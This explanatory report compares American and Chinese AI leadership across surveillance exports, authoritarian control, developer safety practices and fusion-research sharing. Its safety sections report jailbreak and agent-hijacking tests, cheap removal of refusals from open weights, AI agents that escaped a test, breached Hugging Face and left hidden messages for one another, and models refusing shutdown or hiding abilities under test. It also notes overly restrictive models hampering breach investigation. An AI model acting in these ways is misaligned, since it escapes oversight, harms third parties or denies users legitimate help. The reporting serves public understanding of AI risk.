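The Chinese government relies on companies to carry out censorship. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains that since March 2022 large platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms with China's internet regulator, and that major updates can trigger security reviews. Similar rules for chatbots require human review of politically sensitive functions. Chinese chatbots typically won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which the army crushed.

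China built nearly all of this while its best models were behind America's. If it stays six months behind the frontier, the CCP will get each new tool six months later than if it kept up, and most surveillance doesn't need the best model. A Chinese lead would probably make Chinese citizens less free somewhat sooner, but the party's power over them depends much more on how capable AI becomes than on who is ahead.

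### What surveillance exports did abroad

The best data on who buys surveillance technology come from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,636 export deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China had the most deals, with 250, followed closely by the United States with 215. American deals were concentrated in mature democracies, while China's were split almost equally between mature democracies and all other countries.

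Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unusual unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a deal that year rose by about seven percentage points, though the margin of error is wide. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern for China's other advanced technologies, for American surveillance AI, or among mature democracies.

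Only one of the 21 countries that bought a lot of this technology during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought little or none. These numbers are small, and if the purchases made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine. Elections also deteriorated by a similar but less certain amount where governments bought American surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the technology caused the decline, since a government that wants more control may both buy cameras and rig elections.

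Carter and Carter tried to isolate the effect of the technology itself by studying 153 projects by Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They modelled how digital repression changed in countries without such projects, fitted the model to each recipient's earlier history, and used it to project what would have happened there without Huawei. The estimated effect is the difference between this projection and what happened. The projects increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering, and the punishment of people for what they wrote online in autocracies, but Carter and Carter found no effect on any of these in democracies.

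Two of their cases show why the results might differ. In Uganda, Huawei engineers helped the police intercept the messages and track the location of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become the president's main opponent. The government ignored laws against this and later passed new ones that gave it more leeway. In Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei technology, the president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data. Prosecutors raided his offices, senior officials resigned, and he closed the unit.

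This is the best evidence that Chinese technology has made people outside China less free, but it covers mostly ordinary telecommunications equipment, so it bears only indirectly on frontier AI. Gagliardone (2020), writing for a South African institute, found that more Chinese financing had not increased authoritarianism in African countries. The two findings are compatible because Gagliardone looked at recipients in general, and an average over democracies and autocracies can hide an effect that exists only in autocracies. An autocracy can also spy on its citizens more without becoming more autocratic by the usual measures.

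Accounts of China pushing its system on the world often overlook demand from buyers. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, found that countries important to Beijing and countries with high crime were both more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance platforms. ICTworks, a site about technology in developing countries, reported little or no evidence that China trained Ethiopian officials in surveillance or that Ethiopia's government turned to China because others refused to sell.

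Governments that buy Chinese surveillance technology also have other suppliers. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes a national internet firewall and a phone-monitoring system that can spy on more than four million people at a time. The first version of the firewall, from 2018, used Canadian technology, and the second is Chinese. Amnesty International also found that companies in Germany, the United States and the United Arab Emirates have supplied Pakistan. If China stopped selling, some governments would pay more or wait longer for a similar system.

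Chinese suppliers can pose an extra risk that foreigners' data will end up in China. In September 2025 hacktivists published internal files from Geedge Networks, a company whose founder helped build China's internet filter. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) lists Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia among Geedge's foreign customers. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge staff manage the customers' systems remotely from China, and that students at a Chinese state laboratory have received data on the customers' internet users.

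Chinese agencies also watch critics abroad. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped an operation, apparently aligned with the Chinese government, that used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals in Asia, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan and Tibetan organisations. HRIC (2026) reports that the operation had run since December 2025. An American lead didn't prevent the operators from using Claude, but Anthropic could detect and stop them because Claude ran on its servers. It couldn't have done so if they had run a Chinese model on their own servers.

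### Could authoritarian rule become permanent?

Authoritarian rulers usually lose power because people stop obeying them. Carter and Carter, writing mainly about sub-Saharan Africa, report that of the autocrats who left power between 1990 and 2021, a quarter were removed by coups or assassinations and 68% by elections, term limits, revolts and other popular pressure. AI could make all of these less likely. Software could identify the organisers of a protest before it began, and a ruler with robot guards would have less to fear from soldiers. Rulers would still die, but a party could use AI to test the loyalty of every possible successor.

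Nobody has seen this happen, and China's recent history gives some reason to doubt it. In November 2022, protests against the government's strict covid controls broke out across the country despite surveillance cameras and censorship. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper so that the police would have no forbidden words to punish. On 7 December, the government announced that it would greatly relax the rules.

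Anastasopoulos and Lian think part of the problem is built into prediction. A system that predicts who will become an opponent needs a threshold for flagging people as risky. A low threshold flags more innocent people, whose anger creates new opposition, and a high one misses more opponents. Suppose a country of a billion adults has 100,000 real organisers. A system that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90,000 organisers and about ten million innocent people. If the government raised the threshold until the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, it would flag only about 100,000 innocent people but might miss half of the organisers.

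They argue that more data and better engineering can't remove this dilemma, because real threats are rare and people change their behaviour to avoid detection. That is convincing for today's systems, but better AI could reduce both kinds of error at once, and a government could have software quietly check all ten million people instead of arresting them. The dilemma would remain, but its consequences might become mild enough for the government to tolerate.

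*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Police can threaten or imprison a person who disobeys, but these methods don't work on software. If AI also takes over much of the economy's work, more citizens will be unemployed and have good reason to be angry. The point about software matters only if AI disobeys, which would be a problem for every country. Angry citizens have brought down governments partly because those governments needed them as workers and soldiers, so a state that no longer needed them might be able to ignore their anger.

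Permanent authoritarian rule is therefore a possibility that deserves attention, though there is almost no direct evidence about it so far. It would require machines that can enforce orders and remain obedient for decades. A Chinese lead could also matter most here, because a government entrenched at home would still face freer and possibly richer rivals unless it had a decisive strategic advantage over them.

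### Comparing American and Chinese stewardship

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is an online forum post by someone who is a citizen of neither China nor the United States. The writer complains that the leaders of American AI companies treat it as an axiom that the United States would use artificial general intelligence (AGI) better than China would. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The writer asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system, and why it should be better under the American one.

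Several commenters point to elections, courts and a free press, which give Americans some chance to notice and correct a bad decision. One adds that American politics could change direction several times while AI is transforming the economy, whereas China's might not change at all. Others cite Xinjiang and the crackdown in Hong Kong. But one commenter expects China to share the wealth from AI more equally, since American wages have stagnated while the very rich have grown richer. Another notes in response that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to give money to consumers even in a weak economy.

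A more ambitious case for an American lead is about the very long term, not only present abuses. If China's ruling party no longer feared losing power, it might relax its control over speech, and most people might live well, though entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed in this way. Even then, a few leaders would still decide everything. Concern for the interests of women, minorities and animals has widened because people were free to argue with those in charge. A society without that freedom could be comfortable and still never correct its moral mistakes. The worry is about the party's rule and not about Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and is a lively democracy.

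Those who think a Chinese lead would be little worse reply that this compares China's actual conduct with America's ideals. The United States has used AI in war and to find and arrest undocumented immigrants, and several of its police forces have tried to predict crime with it. American wealth is also very unequally distributed, so AI could turn the country into an oligarchy. On this view, an American-led future would still be better for people in allied countries, but both outcomes would be bad.

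American checks on power also depend on people, such as the official who resigns, the soldier who refuses an unlawful order, or the employee who talks to a journalist. A president who gave orders to obedient AI instead of people would escape many of these checks, and so would the head of a company that controlled the best model. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass domestic surveillance shows that the danger is real, but also that an American company can refuse the government and take it to court.

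Judging by the evidence from surveillance exports, strong institutions seem to matter more than who made the technology, which favours the American side. On that basis, a Chinese lead would be worse for freedom than an American one as long as American institutions hold, but nobody has tested them against AI that can replace soldiers and officials.

They also protect foreigners much less than Americans. US law lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, so the forum writer's question has no fully reassuring answer. One person who replied also points out that the choice is usually between China getting AGI six to 12 months after the United States and getting it three to six months after, and rarely between AGI in America and AGI in China. That difference in timing matters less for anyone's freedom than the usual comparison of the two systems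 suggests.

### China's stated aims and other countries' preferences

China's government describes its aims abroad as limited. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI whatever their political system. It opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs and forming exclusive groups that hold other countries back. Victor Gao has similarly said that China will never let any country dominate AI. At home, however, Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

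Some Western observers take China's limited aims seriously, arguing that a state can be harsh at home without being aggressive abroad, and that China wants Taiwan but shows little sign of wanting to rule distant countries. Amodei himself has written that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from the CCP's AI-enabled repression. The dossiers on churches and Tibetan groups show that Beijing counts critics in other countries as part of its internal affairs. But most of the public evidence is of China pursuing critics abroad, which is very different from trying to govern the world.

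Respect for sovereignty also means asking few questions about how a customer uses the equipment. Tibetan Review's *China exporting its surveillance state to others to help entrench their power* (2026) cites figures from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, showing that China has held nearly 900 police-training sessions for at least 138 countries since 2000. Customers can still refuse. In Solomon Islands, Chinese police advisers proposed collecting residents' biometric data as part of a village policing scheme, but the scheme was suspended after a public backlash, before they had collected any.

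Many governments would rather have two suppliers than one. Huawei's equipment can be 30% cheaper than its competitors', and a country that can turn to China has more bargaining power with Washington. Citizens don't always benefit. During the Cold War, many autocrats got money by choosing a side, and Carter and Carter note that when the war ended, they lost this leverage and had to allow democratic reforms. Competition between two AI powers could restore that leverage. But in Ghana, a democracy, Huawei's projects helped many more people get online.

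Public opinion outside the two countries doesn't clearly favour either. A Gallup poll found that both countries had a negative net approval rating worldwide. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, more people trusted the United States than China to regulate AI effectively, but more trusted the European Union than either.

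## Are Chinese developers less careful with dangerous systems?

How carefully a company handles powerful AI matters to people in every country. If a model helps someone spread a dangerous virus, the virus won't stay in the country that built the model. Criminals can use Chinese or American models to attack hospitals and banks in either country. An AI system that escapes from a test can also damage companies that had no part in building it, as happened in July 2026.

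A careful developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, trains it to refuse harmful requests, and tells others when something goes wrong. Most published comparisons cover refusals, because outsiders can test those themselves.

### Tests of DeepSeek

In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 with 50 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. R1 blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025). But two American models also failed most of Cisco's tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed 96% and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 86%.

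In the most quoted comparison, from September 2025, CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

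CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

CAISI did this work under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to look for other evidence. *Security Stress Test*, a later report by the safety research group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that even low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time with jailbreaks. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked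 unchanged, so DeepSeek had apparently released a new model without fixing a known weakness.

### Newer models from Moonshot and Z.ai

In April 2026, researchers from nine institutions published a safety assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to a machine-written digest, *Automated draft from LLL*, they found that the model had similar abilities to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer requests about dangerous materials and cooperated more readily with misuse. Anthropic cites the assessment as independent, though some of the researchers came from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

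Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better. In July, CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, although attacks that CAISI tailored to the model succeeded sooner than they did against closed American models.

GLM-5.2's weaknesses were in biology and in hacking tasks without an obviously malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. When CAISI asked it to write working attacks on known software flaws, it refused none of the ten tasks. In a separate test, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

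DeepSeek's 94% is therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general. The tests differ too much to show a trend, but Z.ai has made its model harder to misuse than DeepSeek's models were.

### What refusal tests measure

A refusal test measures how easily someone can misuse a model by typing requests into it, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the answers could do. CAISI graded the biology answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a model that described an unworkable procedure could score as badly as one that described a working one.

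The danger also depends on how capable the model is. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. A weaker model with poor safeguards may still help more criminals than a stronger model with good ones. But if the same help is already cheap and easy to find elsewhere, a new model adds little danger, even if its safeguards are poor.

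In the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their makers' filters in place. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, because someone who downloaded the weights could run them that way. This is a sensible way to measure what a criminal could get, but as a measure of the developers' care, it combines the effect of publishing the weights with the effect of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

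A model can also refuse too much. After a break-in in July, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open-weight AI, needed to work out what the intruder had done. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, drawing on Reuters reporting, says they used GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for this work. A developer can improve its refusal score by making its model less helpful to people who defend networks.

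### Why safeguards come off open-weight models

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, after it has learned dangerous material from its data. That knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can train the model a little further so that it stops refusing, or edit the parts of its internal workings that produce refusals. One tester cut Kimi K2.5's refusals from 100% to 5% in about ten hours, using less than $500 of compute, and the model kept its core abilities.

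*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest Chinese account of this problem. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, wrote it with staff from Z.ai. Tse and colleagues point out that a company with a closed model can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair faults for everyone at once. It can do none of this for an open model once people have downloaded the weights. A skilled team can also remove the safeguards and repost the model for people who couldn't remove them themselves. The largest models still need a lot of compute to run, so Tse and colleagues worry mainly about well-resourced groups misusing those.

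Leaving hazardous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because no one can bring back knowledge that the model never had, though a user can still supply the information from elsewhere. Attempts to make a trained model forget such material have worked less well. Researchers have undone some of the best methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

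All of this applies equally to American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. It matters more for China because Chinese companies publish the weights of more of their strongest models. They sometimes delay publication. Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then offered it more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is an improvement because it gives defenders a head start, but Z.ai can't take the weights back if someone later finds a danger its evaluations missed.

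### China's rules on politics and on catastrophe

China regulates chatbots heavily, but its oldest and strictest rules are mainly about what chatbots say. *China's AI Landscape* describes a formal registry, security assessments and categories of content that regulators want to censor. Beijing can hold back a product when it wants to. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed launching chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules.

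A model that follows Chinese censorship rules may still help a hacker. CAISI measured the two separately and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. That is a good reason not to rely on DeepSeek for Chinese history, but it isn't evidence that the model is more likely to help someone build a weapon. Strict political rules also aren't evidence that a developer is careful about catastrophic risks.

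China has mostly issued guidance on those risks. TC260, a national standards committee, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The committee wrote that it could not rule out AI one day obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power. In version 2.0, published in September 2025, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. This version also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the dangers.

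The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is more concrete, describing models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. The committee's list of dangers is also much wider than the one usually discussed in Washington. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean comparison, points out that the list includes threats to ideological security and other countries' export controls. Chinese and American officials who agree that "AI safety" is important may therefore mean partly different things by it.

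Binding rules on these dangers are beginning to appear. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They required developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final decision. Officials are also drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world. But an amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that mentions AI risk monitoring created no new duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

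### Chinese safety research and what companies publish

Chinese research on catastrophic risks has grown since 2024. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a risk framework for frontier models. It uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory then tested models in seven risk areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory's updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds 17 harder hacking scenarios and a method for having AI find and repair flaws.

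Other groups do similar work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of frontier-risk tests built mainly at research institutes in Beijing. Concordia AI runs a monitoring service that covers 15 leading developers worldwide and tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In 2026 Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to *AI Safety in China*.

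Most of this work comes from institutes and a social enterprise, and it makes a company's models safer only if the company acts on it. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that only three of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these companies, but CAISI's later work is consistent with its account. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it reported no results of its own for hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards.

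Companies may test more than they publish. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, released safety evaluations of 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the academy's tests have found high risks, but it has anonymised most of the results. Customers and foreign researchers therefore can't learn which model has which fault, though regulators may.

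A review in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that made voluntary commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. DeepSeek didn't join the second round of China's own voluntary commitments.

### American companies by the same standard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of companies. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 2026. Seven experts then graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

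| Company | Country | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
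| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese ones about 0.7. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between those averages, so you learn less from a developer's country than from which company it is. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and above Meta. The index probably understates precautions that Chinese companies take privately or at a regulator's request, because much of its evidence comes from what companies have published or told the institute. Even so, none of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework.

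The panel gave no company, including the leaders, more than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, in some cases because competitors might carry on.

The federal government itself requires little of AI developers. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, criticizes developers for measuring safety in private against standards they set themselves. A presidential order of June 2026 told agencies to create a pre-release review, but participation is voluntary. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The American system therefore relies heavily on companies' own care, with occasional abrupt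 intervention by the government.

That care failed at OpenAI in July 2026. During tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of the test, compromised the company's own research systems, and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that several of the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model carried out most of this activity. Hugging Face first announced the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. About a week later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had caused it, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026).

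A refusal test would not have predicted the break-in, since nobody had asked the agents for anything illegal in the ordinary sense and OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards. OpenAI failed in how it contained and monitored its systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reported that agents had been leaving one another hidden messages for months beforehand, which OpenAI could have found. To its credit, the company later published a technical report on what had gone wrong.

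In August, researchers said that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had also bypassed a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. Moonshot didn't respond when Reuters asked about it. We don't know whether Chinese companies have had worse accidents, because an internal accident usually becomes public only if the developer reports it or an outsider is harmed.

The evidence suggests that Chinese developers are less careful in some respects. The leading American companies test more, publish more and make their models harder to misuse than the leading Chinese ones. But the American companies also build the most capable systems, so their mistakes can do more damage, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened at a company that ranked second of nine for safety. Few governments are ready to learn from the next incident. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led World Internet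 Conference review with a co-leader from Cambridge, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

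## Does China's sharing of fusion research show that it would share AI?

Nuclear fusion could one day supply almost unlimited electricity, and China is among the leaders in developing it. Yet China lets foreign scientists run experiments on its fusion machines, and European laboratories are helping plan research on its newest one. Some people argue that if China shares a technology as valuable as fusion, it would probably share AI too, and that a Chinese lead in AI would therefore be nothing to fear.

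They are partly right about fusion. In January 2025 a Chinese machine called EAST kept its fuel at 100 million °C for 1,066 seconds, a world record. Lashanlo (2026) writes in *Nuclear Fusion and its National Security Considerations* that China holds more fusion patents than any other country and by one estimate trains ten times as many PhDs in the field as the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) cites an estimate that China has invested at least $6.5 billion in fusion since 2023. About $5.1 billion of that came from the government, roughly twice the main US fusion research budget over the same period. The estimate is from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that wants the US government to spend much more on fusion.

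But China and the United States each lead in parts of fusion. American companies have attracted more than half of the world's private investment in it, and an American laboratory is the only one to have got more energy out of fusion fuel than it put in.

### How fusion machines work

Fusion, which powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most researchers use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and have to heat them to more than 100 million °C to make them fuse. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their atoms. EAST is a tokamak, the most common kind of fusion machine, which uses powerful magnets to hold the plasma away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped chamber.

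Laser fusion instead uses lasers to crush a tiny pellet of fuel so fast that it fuses before it can fly apart. Each burst lasts less than a billionth of a second, and the conditions inside the pellet resemble those in a nuclear explosion.

Researchers judge a fusion experiment by its gain, Q:

Q = energy released by fusion / energy used to heat the fuel

In December 2022, lasers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules, an energy gain (Q) of about 1.5. That figure leaves out the electricity needed to run the lasers. A power station would also have to make up for that electricity, keep the process going, and turn the heat into electricity. Nobody has yet done all of this.

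### Why governments stopped keeping fusion secret

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began fusion research in secret in the early 1950s, alongside their work on the hydrogen bomb. In April 1956 the Soviet leaders visited Britain and brought Igor Kurchatov, the head of their nuclear programme. He lectured to 300 physicists at Harwell, the centre of British nuclear research, and described six years of Soviet fusion experiments using equations, diagrams and photographs. According to *60 years ago*, a history published by the international fusion project ITER, many Western officials suspected a trick to make naive physicists give away state secrets.

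It took two years to persuade them. By September 1958, when fusion scientists from both sides met at a United Nations conference in Geneva, the three governments had agreed to publish their work on magnetic fusion. They had several reasons to think this was safe. Nobody was close to a working reactor, and the British machine ZETA had turned out to hold its plasma much less well than its builders believed. The three countries had also tried very similar methods, so secrecy had protected little and had made them repeat one another's work. Politicians came to accept that magnetic fusion was basic science with no military importance at that stage. The Soviet Union also already had the hydrogen bomb, so it risked little by sharing.

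Governments stayed secretive where these reasons didn't apply. They kept research on laser fusion classified for decades because its physics is so close to that of nuclear weapons. They were also more willing to publish results than to build things together. In 1958 British officials worked to weaken a plan for joint European fusion research, and Britain soon built a large fusion laboratory of its own.

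The Soviet example also shows that a government can share fusion research sincerely and still be a danger to other countries. Six months after Kurchatov's lecture, Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary. Russia still delivers parts for the international fusion project in France while it fights a war in Ukraine. So even a perfect record of sharing wouldn't prove that a Chinese lead in AI was safe.

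### How China caught up

Twenty years ago China was a minor player in fusion, and it caught up partly with foreign help. American and Chinese officials began formal cooperation on magnetic fusion in 1983. Scott Hsu, who used to coordinate fusion work at the US Energy Department and now invests in fusion companies, told The Wire China that China's EAST tokamak largely followed an American design that nobody had built. Americans helped start the machine up in 2006. It runs on a control system developed for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, according to Berkeley Lab's *Science DMZ Fuels Fusion Research*.

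The Americans also gained from this. Lanctot (2021), an Energy Department official, listed some of the benefits at a joint US-China workshop. Chinese engineers helped install a new antenna on DIII-D. A plasma operating method developed on DIII-D was sustained for 60 seconds on EAST, whose superconducting magnets allow longer experiments. American teams also ran EAST remotely during a "third shift", and used the same methods to run DIII-D when the pandemic kept most of its staff at home.

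China's largest international commitment in fusion is to ITER, a tokamak under construction in southern France. The project grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and China joined in 2003. The European Union pays 45.6% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9% each. All seven members share the results and any intellectual property. The United States had contributed more than $2.9 billion by 2023. The machine won't produce energy from fusion until 2039.

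China's sharing through ITER is therefore a condition of membership. Membership is also a very good bargain, since China pays about one-eleventh of the cost and receives all the results. In a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald, ITER physicist Richard Pitts said that China had learned a great deal from the project and was now using that knowledge to make its own advances.

For most of this history, then, China was behind and had more to learn from its partners than they did from it. Any country in that position would favour openness. China's conduct since it caught up is better evidence of how it behaves with a lead.

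### What foreigners can actually use

China has made several large promises of access since 2024 and has kept some of them. In September 2024, a senior official said China would open 12 nuclear research facilities to foreign scientists, according to Xinhua's *China opens 12 nuclear research facilities to global scientists* (2024). One of them was HL-3, China's largest tokamak. The following spring, research teams from the United States, France, Japan, South Korea, Portugal and Thailand took part in experiments there, as ITER's *Fusion world* reports. Chinese presenters at an event in Vienna said that by September 2026 more than 80 foreign scientists had worked with HL-3 and the research had led to more than 100 papers, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026). The presenters also counted more than 260 research proposals, but the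 article doesn't mention how many were accepted.

In March 2026 China named EAST as one of ten scientific facilities it would open to researchers worldwide that year, according to Xinhua's *China to open 10 major scientific facilities to international academia in 2026* (2026). This was less of a change than it sounds, because Americans had worked on EAST since its start-up, and in January 2024 more than 30 ITER researchers came for nine days of joint experiments while over 100 scientists took part online (Ye and Zhao, *ITER Scientists Conduct Joint Experiments with China's "Artificial Sun" EAST Team*, 2024). The announcement might matter more to countries that had no earlier agreement with the Chinese institute, but it didn't specify the terms or the number of places.

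The most ambitious offer concerns BEST, a tokamak whose designers want a gain above five. It is under construction in the eastern city of Hefei. On 24 November 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched an international research programme around the machine, and foreign scientists signed the Hefei Fusion Declaration, which calls for openness and knowledge sharing. The scientists came from more than a dozen countries, including France, Britain, Germany and Italy, according to The Star's *Amid global fusion energy race, Europe’s top nuclear minds are betting on China* (2025). The Chinese institute's own account, *Hefei Launches New Program to Advance Burning Plasma Fusion Research* (Zhao, 2025), lists ITER, the European fusion community and research institutes as signatories but no governments, although The Wire China called the declaration a partnership with ten countries. South Korea and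 Japan did not sign.

Gianfranco Federici, who manages the research programme of EUROfusion, a consortium of European fusion laboratories, told the state newspaper China Daily that the declaration was an example of how to overcome conflict by working towards a common goal. On the day of the ceremony, EUROfusion and the Chinese institute also published something more definite, a joint research plan for BEST (EUROfusion, 2025). They will choose research goals and prepare experiments together, and share the use of the machine, under a plan for managing the technology involved. A senior EUROfusion scientist expects BEST to help with problems that ITER and future power plants will face, according to EUROfusion's *Europe and China Strengthen Ties for Fusion Future*.

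But nobody has run an experiment on BEST yet, because China hasn't finished building it. Assembly was a little over half complete in October 2026, according to *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. The institute hopes to produce the first plasma in 2027. China's offer will face a harder test once BEST produces results that no other country can get.

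A visiting physicist can learn how plasma behaves in HL-3 without learning how to manufacture its parts. At the Vienna event, the Chinese presenters stressed that they held the "independent intellectual property rights" to HL-3's new heating system. The closest equivalent to this kind of access in AI would be to let foreign researchers query China's best model without telling them how to train one.

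### The Americans who stayed away

In October 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, held its fusion conference in Chengdu, China. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, noticed that no Americans were there. The US Energy Department had discouraged them from going, according to five people who spoke to The Wire China and three researchers who spoke to the New York Times. Scientists had heard that summer that they might lose government funding if they attended. The department did not respond to either outlet. It helped organise a rival programme in Washington the same week, which scientists from Japan, South Korea, Britain, Germany and Italy attended.

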